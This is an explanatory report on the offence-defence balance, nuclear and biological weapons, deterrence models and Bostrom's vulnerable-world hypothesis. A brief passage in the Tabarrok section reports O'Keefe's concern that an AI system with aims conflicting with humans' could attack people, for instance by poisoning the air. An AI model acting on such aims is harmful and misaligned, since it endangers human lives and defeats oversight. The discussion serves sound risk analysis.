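# The offence-defence balance and whether decisive dangerous capabilities force centralised control

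## The question and the background it needs

A capability is decisive if the actor who has it can determine what happens to everyone else, whatever they do in response. Some weapons, and perhaps some other technologies, may be decisive. A state with the only arsenal of its kind might dictate terms to all its rivals. A small group with a lethal enough pathogen might kill people on every continent before anyone could stop the spread.

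Suppose a dangerous capability is decisive, meaning that one actor's access to it is enough to determine the outcome for everyone. Must someone then control it on everyone's behalf to prevent its eventual use? People have asked this about nuclear weapons since 1945, then about engineered diseases, and more recently about artificial intelligence. A recurring answer is that the only lasting outcomes are control by one authority and catastrophe. The dispute is partly about the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, because access to a weapon determines little if the intended victims can easily protect themselves.

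The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a widely discussed recent version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at policing individuals, solving problems between states, or both. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

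This report follows Bostrom in using "catastrophe" to mean an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today), or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. The Second World War, by the usual estimates, killed about 3 per cent of the people then living. "Central control" means that one authority decides who may hold or use a capability and can enforce its decision on everyone. A world government would count, and so would an agency that owned every uranium-enrichment plant on earth but controlled nothing else.

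### Why nuclear weapons are hard to make

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which the nucleus of a heavy atom splits and releases neutrons that split further nuclei. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain this fast enough to explode. Every nuclear weapon needs some, including the much more powerful thermonuclear type, which uses a fission explosion to set off fusion. In practice, weapons use highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Friederike Frieß and colleagues describe how states produce each in an appendix to *World nuclear forces* (2026), Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

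Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium in gas centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel with up to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers usually want over 90 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors track such material, has historically classed uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as directly usable in weapons, although some studies find that uranium enriched to more than 10 per cent could make a practical weapon.

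Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel, which is intensely radioactive.

A bomb takes several kilograms of either material. Building and running the plant that makes the material is therefore harder than learning how a bomb works. Frieß and colleagues list significant enrichment facilities in only fourteen countries, and not all of the facilities are running. Russia and the United States together hold more than nine-tenths of the world's highly enriched uranium. Fissile material is thus a choke point, meaning something that an attacker needs and only a few suppliers control.

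Plants of this size are also hard to hide and easy to attack. In May 2025 the IAEA could still estimate Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, at 408.6 kilograms. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next month and again in early 2026, and by March 2026 the material was no longer under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. Frieß and colleagues now list the state of the enrichment plants as uncertain.

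No government arranged for the bomb to depend on a scarce material. It is a fact of physics, and Bostrom calls it luck.

### Why biological weapons are different

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms, or poisons taken from living things, to harm people, animals or crops. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Gregory Koblentz, 2003) distinguishes pathogens, which are microorganisms such as bacteria, viruses and fungi, from toxins, which are non-living molecules that do not replicate in the body.

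The need to find kilograms of plutonium protects the world from home-made nuclear weapons. Pathogens present no such obstacle, because they replicate and anyone with a living sample can grow more. Some, such as smallpox and plague, also continue to spread after an attack by passing from one victim to the next, whereas anthrax in practice harms only the people the attacker exposes to it.

The equipment is no great obstacle either, because most of it is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and hostile uses. A fermenter, the tank in which a factory grows microbes, can produce vaccine, beer or a weapon. Nuclear technology is also dual-use. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a warhead, and Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium under international safeguards, more than the 38.4 tonnes that the United States has in or available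 for its weapons. But enrichment plants are few and large, whereas laboratories and fermenters are widespread, and hospitals and drug companies have good reasons to own them.

Koblentz cites a 1993 estimate by the Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory body of the US Congress, that a simple fermentation plant suitable for biological agents would cost $10 million and facilities for fissile material would cost hundreds of millions. In 1999 a US defence agency built a small fermentation plant of this kind for $1.6 million. These figures are old, and a working weapon requires much more than a plant. US military intelligence put the cost of Iraq's whole biological programme at $100–200 million.

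The possible harm is still enormous. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that one anthrax attack could cause up to 3 million casualties, which is comparable to a thermonuclear weapon. Koblentz lists several drawbacks for the attacker: the effects are delayed, wind and sunlight can spoil them, the attacker's own side may fall ill, and the ground may stay contaminated for a long time. He thinks careful planning could make up for most of these.

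### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by changing what the opponent expects to result from it. There are two standard ways to do this.

Deterrence by punishment works by threatening retaliation. The defender may be unable to stop an attack, but the attacker expects to lose more from the retaliation than it could gain from the attack. For example, a government that could destroy a rival's capital does not do so because it expects to lose its own in return.

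Deterrence by denial means that an attacker holds back because they expect the attack to achieve too little, whether or not anyone would retaliate. For example, someone who wants to start a smallpox epidemic has little reason to try it in a country where everyone is vaccinated.

Punishment works between nuclear powers only if the victim can still retaliate. A state has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive a surprise attack and still inflict unacceptable damage. The usual example is a submarine with nuclear missiles, because an enemy could destroy every airfield and missile silo on land and still be unable to find the submarine. China seems to be working on this capability now. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have deployed up to 34 warheads with its operational forces. They base this partly on private statements by US officials that a Chinese submarine on near-continuous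 patrol may carry some. They suggest that the purpose would appear to be a stronger second strike once the early-warning system China is developing is in place.

Biological weapons fit this scheme badly. Punishment requires knowing who attacked, and an attacker can release an invisible, odourless cloud miles upwind and be gone before the first patients appear with what looks like an ordinary illness. A threat also deters only those who know about it, and states keep their biological programmes secret. Koblentz concludes that biological weapons do not give their owners the deterrent benefits of nuclear ones.

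### Who holds what

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a count that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, gives these estimates for the beginning of 2026. The military stockpile includes only warheads that armed forces could use, while the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | Military stockpile | Total warheads |
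| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300, with most of the reduction in the 1990s. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The usable stockpile has begun to grow again, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025. Roughly 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

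All of these numbers are estimates, some much more reliable than others. Israel publishes almost nothing about its arsenal, and the figure for North Korea is a guess at how many warheads it has assembled from material that might be enough for at least 90. Even the American and Russian figures have become harder to check since New START, the last treaty under which the two countries declared their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

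Nobody can draw up a similar table for biological weapons, because no state openly claims to have any. An international ban on their use in war dates from the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, went further and outlawed the weapons themselves, including their development, production and stockpiling. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts 189 member states in its *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed without ratifying, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. (SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, another chapter of the 2026 yearbook, puts the membership at 190.)

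Dual use shaped the wording of the ban. Vaccine researchers need anthrax bacteria, so a treaty could hardly forbid states to keep them. Article I bans biological agents and toxins only where their kind or amount cannot be justified by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it. Whether a culture is lawful can therefore depend on what its owner intends to do with it.

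The Convention has no verification provisions, so no outside body checks that members keep their promise. It has no equivalent of the IAEA inspectors who measure stocks of uranium. A member that suspects another of cheating may consult that member or, according to the summary of Article VI in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Members have also agreed to submit yearly declarations on subjects including their high-security laboratories and biodefence programmes, but these are self-reported.

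Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention stopped in 2001. Verification has been back on a working group's agenda since the 2022 review conference. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates in August 2026 were still discussing what a further working group on verification should cover and whether any eventual arrangement could be legally binding. The present group decides by consensus, and its last session is due on 7–11 December.

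### Why these are the two standard cases

Both weapons can kill enough people to make the question of control worth asking, but they differ in how many actors could ever have them.

Nuclear weapons have existed for more than eighty years. Bostrom notes that no non-state actor is believed ever to have possessed one, and that nobody has used one in an attack since the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This history provides a long record of what a handful of governments do with an overwhelming weapon, though it covers only one weapon in one period.

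The concern with biological weapons is that many more people could acquire them. UNODA describes them as easier to develop, move and conceal than other weapons of mass destruction, and sees a growing risk that terrorist groups will obtain and use them. According to SIPRI, advances in artificial intelligence, synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and organisms) and laboratory automation are making the life sciences faster and more accessible, for both beneficial and harmful uses. Bostrom gives the example of a future in which do-it-yourself tools let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions.

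That future is a conjecture. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American media outlets and Senate offices, killing five people and infecting seventeen others.

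## What the offence-defence balance measures

Scholars have tried to make the offence-defence balance measurable, at least in principle. The idea comes from the study of war between states, and most work on it concerns armies trying to take territory.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account in 1978. In his usage, offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to defend one's own, and defence has the advantage when the reverse is true. Jervis noticed that this definition combines two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

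Striking first can be advantageous even when defence is cheap. Suppose two states could protect their missiles cheaply but neither has yet done so. In a crisis, each would be tempted to fire first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann therefore proposed in 1998 that scholars treat the advantage of striking first as a separate concept and use "balance" only for the relative cost of attack and defence. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses the term in the same way.

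### Jervis's four cases

Jervis wanted to explain why states that would all be content to keep what they have still end up threatening each other. His answer was the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer often make its neighbours less safe. How severe the dilemma is depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A new fortress need not alarm the neighbours because it can't be used to invade them, but tanks could be meant for attack or defence.

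| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma exists, but states can often all be reasonably secure at once. |
| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get some warning, because an aggressor has to buy offensive arms. | Doubly stable. |

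Jervis thought most of history came closest to the top right-hand case, because fortifications and natural obstacles usually make attacking harder. No period fitted the top left-hand case exactly, but Europe before 1914 came close. Jervis admitted, however, that his theory could not easily explain how the great powers had got through several earlier crises without war.

Nuclear weapons reverse some of these labels. Jervis counted missile submarines as defensive. They can destroy cities but are not much use for finding and sinking other submarines, so a state that buys more of them does not weaken its rival's ability to retaliate. He counted a system that shields cities from missiles as offensive, because its owner could attack with less fear of retaliation.

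### The balance as a ratio of costs

The most common way to measure the balance is to compare what the two sides must spend. In an example Sean Lynn-Jones gave in 1995, the balance is 3:1 if an attacker has to invest $3 million in its forces to defeat a defender that has invested $1 million. If better artillery let the attacker win with $1.5 million, the balance would shift towards offence, to 1.5:1. Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance in nearly the same way, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

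Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that Lynn-Jones's version assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending. On that assumption, if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million. There is no reason to expect this in general. Suppose a wall along a whole border costs $10 million. A defender who spends $5 million gets half a wall, which the attacker can walk round, so the next $5 million buys far more safety than the first. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this problem by defining the ratio for a given level of spending by the defender, but the balance is then no longer a single number, because it can change as the defender spends more.

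### Easy conquest as a cause of war

People care about the balance mainly because many scholars think easy conquest causes war. Stephen Van Evera argued for this in 1998. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, summarises the reasoning he shares with Jervis and others. When conquest is easy, an ambitious government is more likely to attack because it expects to win. A government with no ambitions may attack too, because it would rather fight as the invader than as the defender. And when a state builds up its army for protection, its neighbours have more reason to fear the build-up.

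The usual example is the outbreak of war in 1914. According to Jervis, most decision-makers expected a short, cheap war in which whoever moved first would gain a huge advantage. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis says that if governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. The example is awkward because a belief in easy conquest helped to cause the war when conquest was actually hard. Van Evera accepts this. He thinks that the real balance has usually favoured defence, and that governments' beliefs about the balance matter most for the outbreak of war.

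This rescues the theory but makes it less useful for judging a new weapon. If governments act on mistaken beliefs, we cannot reliably predict from the facts about a weapon whether someone will start a war with it. Governments are often mistaken, usually because they think attacking will be easier than it is. Bressler and colleagues list six invasions that the attackers expected to be swift but that became years-long wars of attrition: Japan's of Korea in 1592, Austria-Hungary's of Serbia in 1914, Japan's of China in 1937, Germany's of the Soviet Union in 1941, North Korea's of South Korea in 1950 and Iraq's of Iran in 1980.

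A more basic objection is that scholars have not agreed how to measure the balance, or even what to count. Some count only technology, while others add geography, military doctrine and morale. Some apply the idea to whole wars and others to single campaigns. Which factors they count makes a big difference. In 1940 Germany put nearly all its tanks into independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry, while France spread more of its tanks among its infantry units. The German approach favoured attack much more. Geography can matter just as much. Napoleon's armies moved fast through Austria and Prussia because they could live off the farmland, but in Russia, which was poorer and less densely farmed, they had to drag supply columns behind them.

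Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that it is often better to speak of "an" offence-defence balance than of "the" balance, because the balance depends on who is fighting, what the attacker wants and what kind of conflict it is. On this view, neither biotechnology nor artificial intelligence has a single balance, although there may be one for, say, a small group trying to start an epidemic in a country with good hospitals.

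Scholars even dispute the link between an advantage for offence and war. James Fearon has suggested that an advantage for offence on land might make the results of wars harder to predict, which could deter cautious leaders from fighting. Erik Gartzke has suggested that an advantage for offence in cyberspace might help states defend themselves in the physical world.

### What happens when both sides invest more

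Garfinkel and Dafoe try to make the concept precise with a contest success function, a tool that economists use to study conflict. It is a rule that takes what each side has invested and returns how well the attacker can expect to do:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the attacker's expected success. Success might be the area of land captured, or it might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, in which case E[S] is the attacker's probability of winning. Investment might be in dollars, armoured divisions or hours of work.

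Such a function gives two measures of the balance. One can ask what ratio of spending would give the attacker a chosen level of success, which is a more general form of Lynn-Jones's question. Or one can ask how successful the attacker would be at a given ratio, such as equal spending. Both answers may depend on how much the defender is spending, so they may change if both sides double their investment.

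In two simple models, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

The first model is of an invasion, in which a defender has to guard a border without knowing where the attack will come. The attacker needs more troops than the defender at whichever point it attacks, because advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover. A traditional rule of thumb is three attackers for each defender. Only so many troops can usefully fight at one point before they get in each other's way. The defender does best by spreading its forces evenly, and the attacker does best by massing its forces as densely as it can at as few points as possible.

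Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a border of ten points and a required advantage of two to one. The results in the table follow from their formula. Both sides have the same total force, and one unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at a single point.

| Total force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
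| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With two units each, the attacker sends one unit to each of two points. At each point it meets 0.2 units of defenders and loses twice that number, so 0.6 units get through, or 1.2 in total. With five units each, the defender has 0.5 units at every point. The attacker still cannot send more than one unit to any point, and it loses that whole unit, so none of its force gets through.

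The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the pattern reasonably well. The Allies used a long deception campaign to keep German forces spread along the coast, and even so Sword Beach, one of the five landing beaches, was congested. Germany might have held every plausible beach if both armies had been much larger, and the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve anything if both had been much smaller.

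Their second model is about zero days, which are flaws in software that its makers and users do not know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, used four of them in Windows. In the model, attackers and defenders both search for flaws, and any flaw that the defender finds is useless to the attacker. Each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, nobody introduces new flaws, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort. If there are N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the number that the attacker can expect to have to itself is

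E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws, because the defender has probably found a different one. The attacker can expect 2.5 if each side finds five, and will have none if each side finds all ten.

An attacker may need only one flaw, however, and then the average number is less important than the chance of having at least one. This can be worked out for a simplified version of the model. Suppose that each side finds any given flaw with probability x. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is x(1 − x). The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is

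1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10

| Chance of finding each flaw (x) | Flaws that only the attacker has, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1% |

The rise and fall are still there, but the fall comes very late. When both sides find 90 per cent of the flaws, the defender is no safer than when both found 10 per cent. The number of flaws also matters. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, and both sides finding 99 per cent of them, the attacker would almost certainly still have one that the defender had missed. Defence does win eventually in this model, but when the attacker needs only one gap, the defender has to find practically every flaw first.

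Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that in both of their models, the attack has to go through one of a limited number of openings. A defender who fully covers an opening can stop the attack there, and one with enough resources can cover them all. Until then, the attacker can exploit whatever the defender has left uncovered. These conditions are enough to produce the pattern, though it could also arise in other ways.

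They do not always hold. For example, a warship might defend itself with interceptors that each have a 50 per cent chance of stopping an incoming missile. If the attacker fires ten missiles and the ship fires ten interceptors, five missiles get through on average. If each side fires a hundred, fifty get through, so more investment by both sides helps the attacker. Defence would catch up only if the ship could fill the sky with interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt it could, because the interceptors would obstruct and hit one another. They think defensive drones might do better against a swarm of attacking drones, since drones can hover and coordinate, but they are far from certain. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

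The software model also has caveats. If both sides use similar search tools, they tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If programmers add new flaws faster than anyone finds the old ones, the defender never catches up. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-run effect of automated search was ambiguous for this kind of reason. They thought defenders would clearly gain in the long run only if they could find a large majority of their own flaws faster than new ones appeared.

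### Why the middle can be the worst place

In Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's model, states are best off when defence has a large advantage, worse off when offence has a large advantage, and worst off somewhere in between. They therefore argue that making offence easier does not always make the world worse, even if easy conquest causes war.

The model has two identical states. In each period they decide how much of their resources to spend on arms, and then whether to attack. If neither attacks, they divide whatever they were disputing and go on to the next period. If there is a war, the loser disappears for good. The winner takes everything and never needs to buy arms again. An attacker with arms a, facing a defender with arms d, wins with probability

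m × a / (m × a + d)

where m is the offence-defence balance. If the two sides have equal arms, the attacker wins 25 per cent of the time when m is 1/3, 50 per cent when m is 1, and 75 per cent when m is 3.

When m is very low, a small army is enough to deter an attack, and both states can spend nearly everything on other things. As m rises, deterrence takes a bigger army, which leaves less for everything else. Eventually neither state can afford an army big enough to deter the other, and they fight.

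As m rises further, extra arms make less difference, because they matter most when neither attack nor defence has an advantage. If m is 1 and the sides are equal, an attacker who doubles its army raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67 per cent. If m is 9, doubling the army only raises the chance from 90 to 95 per cent. The outcome then depends mainly on who attacks, and states that care enough about the present will put less of their wealth into fighting. In a longer version of the model, where a war is a series of operations, wars also end sooner when attack is easy. War is therefore less ruinous at the higher level of offensive advantage, though it is bad at both.

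A shift towards offence can end a rivalry by leaving a single authority, which is why it matters for the argument about central control. Part of the gain from a decisive war is that only one state remains, so nobody has to pay for deterrence. The authors give the example of Japan, where rival warlords fought for over a century until three successive leaders found ways to conquer and hold large territories. The last of them began the long peace of the Edo period, which lasted from 1600 to 1868. The authors regard this outcome as an improvement on endless war.

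Bressler and colleagues do not recommend conquest. They say that a strong defence is best, that merging peacefully is better than merging by war, and that governments often overrate their chances. Their model also has limits. It measures welfare in resources, adds up the two states' totals, and leaves out any third state that might join in. There is also an exception, which they illustrate with two nuclear powers that have second-strike capabilities. If the losses from a war would make even certain victory worse than peace, neither state attacks, whatever the value of m. This exception depends on both sides caring about the losses, which is a fair assumption about most governments but a poor one about somebody who wants to destroy as much as possible.

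### Does the balance ever change?

This would matter less if new technology hardly affected the balance. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that the historical record shows few signs of large shifts. The death rate from war varies enormously from year to year, but he finds almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though warfare moved from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks.

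His tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it has taken, and a hacker must secure their own systems. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore helps its owner attack but also makes it harder for them to defend what they have.

Cullen O'Keefe's main objection, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, is that deaths in war do not measure the balance, which is normally defined for a pair of states and a piece of territory. Easy attack may lead to more wars, but strong defence may make wars longer and deadlier, as it did in the First World War. The death rate could therefore stay flat while the balance changed a great deal. He thinks control of territory would be a better indicator. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 per cent of the world's land, and he is confident that the four strongest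 groups of 100,000 years ago held far less than 1 per cent.

He also thinks that the long-run trend is the wrong thing to look at, because even a temporary advantage can be enough for an enemy to conquer or wipe out a society. He is particularly concerned about an AI system whose aims conflict with those of humans. Such a system might not have to defend itself against its own weapons. For example, it could poison the air without harming itself, because it doesn't need to breathe.

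O'Keefe reads the same graph as showing that the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600, even though the typical war has not. A commenter on his post offered a different explanation, that twentieth-century wars may only have involved more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the population, by the commenter's figure, but barely affected the world total because the rest of the world was not involved.

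O'Keefe is right that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, but Tabarrok's evidence still counts against the assumption that a big change in technology must make war much more or less deadly.

Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's post, named technologies that seem to have shifted the balance. Castles favoured defence until cannons could knock them down, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured it again in 1914. He agreed with Tabarrok that such shifts need not change how often large wars happen, but thought cheap weapons might matter much more for violence by small groups.

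Tabarrok's explanation is also weakest for small groups. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease is not trying to defend anything. The pseudonymous writer Gwern added that we cannot judge the danger of unused weapons from a graph of past deaths. He thinks it is feasible to build nuclear bombs much larger than any built so far, and bombs designed to spread long-lasting radioactivity. Fewer than ten governments have ever been able to consider such weapons, so the fact that none has used one is weak evidence.

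### What a cost ratio leaves out

A cost ratio is most informative when two roughly comparable sides expect to fight again. If it takes $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, a defender who loses a province can work out what it should have spent, rebuild, and defend itself better next time. Companies do much the same after a cyberattack.

The ratio measures what an attacker needs to succeed, but not how much harm a success does. It would be 3:1 whether the loser gave up a province or ceased to exist. It also leaves out the number of people who might attack. A defender who can outspend any one attacker may still face thousands of them, and for some capabilities a single successful attack could be decisive.

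## Three ways in which one actor's access can be decisive

Suppose a weapon can destroy a country. If only one government has it, everyone else may have to do what that government wants. If two governments have it, and whichever fires first will wipe out the other's arsenal, each has to worry that the other will fire first. If any competent student can build it in a garage, everyone has to worry about the student most willing to use it. One actor's access is decisive in all three cases, but the remedies differ and can conflict. Letting a second government have the weapon might restrain the first, whereas letting a second student have it only adds another person who might use it.

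The last column of this table gives the nearest type in Bostrom's classification of the ways in which technology could make civilisation vulnerable.

| Kind of capability | Who is dangerous | Why | What would remove the danger | Bostrom's type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Decisive over rivals:** sole possession lets the holder impose its will on all others | The holder | Nobody can stop it or hit back | A rival that catches up, a defence, or firm limits on the holder | None |
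| **Decisive if used first:** several actors have it, and whoever strikes first escapes serious retaliation | Every holder, even a peaceful one | Waiting may be fatal | Forces that survive a first strike, or holders that trust each other | Type-2a, "safe first strike" |
| **Decisive in anyone's hands:** any single holder can cause a catastrophe | The least restrained holder | Among enough people, somebody will want to | Keeping it from nearly everyone, stopping attackers in time, or a defence | Type-1, "easy nukes" |

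### A lone holder

An actor that alone holds a decisive capability can be dangerous with ordinary motives, such as wanting land or obedience. Bostrom mentions the European inventions that let people cross oceans and fight on the other side. For the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, these were civilisation-destroying technologies. Dominance can also bring a kind of peace. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes the peace of the Roman Empire to Rome constantly pre-empting supposed outside threats until none remained.

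Bostrom classifies the ways in which a new technology could make the devastation of civilisation very likely, so his classification has no type for sole possession. A lone holder of a weapon might get everything it wants by making threats, without devastating anything. If it had a strong incentive to use the weapon on a huge scale, the case would fit his Type-2a. This omission matters for the argument about central control because an authority with sole control of a weapon is also a lone holder.

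### Holders who fear each other

When a weapon protects whoever uses it first, a government may attack out of fear. Bostrom describes how this could have happened in the Cold War. Suppose missile submarines had been easy to track, missile launches had been very hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion could have destroyed other warheads over a much wider area than it really can. Neither superpower could then have relied on retaliating, either with weapons that survived an attack or by launching before the enemy's missiles arrived. Whoever fired first would have come through fairly unscathed, or at least expected to. The temptation to fire first in a crisis would have been even stronger if conquest had been very profitable, for example because new manufacturing methods had made raw materials much more valuable.

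This temptation affects normal governments. Bostrom says that a handful of actors having first-strike capability would not be so alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to use it. But the problem is easier to fix because so few actors have the capability. A secure ability to retaliate would remove the reason to fire first, as would better relations. Bostrom gives the example of Finland and Sweden, whose attitudes to each other would make even this situation much less alarming.

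The political scientist Morton Kaplan imagined giving this power to every state. In his "unit veto system", any state, however small and weak, can destroy any other before being destroyed itself. This is one of six models of the international system that the economist Boulding summarises in *Theoretical systems and political realities*, his 1958 review of Kaplan's book. The other five form a rough progression from a balance of power among six or seven similar states to a world with only one state left. Boulding thought the prospect of even the smallest nations having hydrogen bombs had clearly inspired the unit veto system. He wrote that no such system had ever existed between states, but that the Colt revolver had apparently produced something like it between people in the Wild West.

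A unit veto would be most dangerous if states had no second-strike capability, because the number of pairs of states that could fear each other grows quickly, from one pair with two states to 45 with ten. Even if states can retaliate, peace requires that no ruler is willing to die to destroy an enemy. The more states there are, the more a unit veto resembles a capability that is decisive in anyone's hands.

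### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only an electric current and a metal object between two sheets of glass, rather than scarce material.

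Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. He could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but few would have agreed without knowing the reason, and telling them would have spread the secret. Even if he and Einstein had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, some of the physicists who lost their jobs would have worked out what the danger was. Others would have leaked the secret, and scientists abroad would have discovered it independently.

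The government could have tried to remove the materials instead, but it could hardly have eliminated metal. It could have banned glass and seized batteries, but pieces of glass would have stayed scattered for a long time and some people would have hidden their batteries. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities. The authorities would have enforced the bans with informers, constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions.

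He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another. If civilisation then recovered, the danger would return as soon as people relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) calls such inventions "recipes for ruin". Nielsen was surprised by how little the energy in a nuclear explosion costs. At about five cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity containing as much energy as a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000. The obstacle to building a bomb is the fissile material.

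Nielsen argues that such a recipe could exist even though nature has never hit on it by accident, because chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while somebody who understands the physics knows where to look. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sands, each grain covered by a thin inert layer. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, which feeds the fire. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sands alight.

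Nielsen's planet makes it plausible that a recipe for ruin could exist without anyone suspecting it, but it isn't evidence that one exists on Earth. He also points out that whether such a recipe exists doesn't depend on physics alone. Whether a germ can start a pandemic, for example, depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already fight it.

### Ease of use and damage per use

A weapon that is harder to make can still be decisive in anyone's hands if each use does enough damage. Bostrom compares two cases in which making a weapon takes five semi-skilled people a year. In "moderately easy nukes", they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, would become much more dangerous, but most cities might well survive. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same work produces a pathogen that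 can kill billions from a single release point. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably be gone within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

Reaching the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths takes 1,200 attacks if each kills a million people, 12 if each kills 100 million, and one if it kills 1.2 billion. A weapon that kills a million people per attack therefore has to be so easy to use that over a thousand people use it before anyone can stop them. Bostrom counts a home-made hydrogen bomb as a Type-1 vulnerability because hundreds of people might each destroy a city, although one person could hardly deliver bombs to hundreds of cities.

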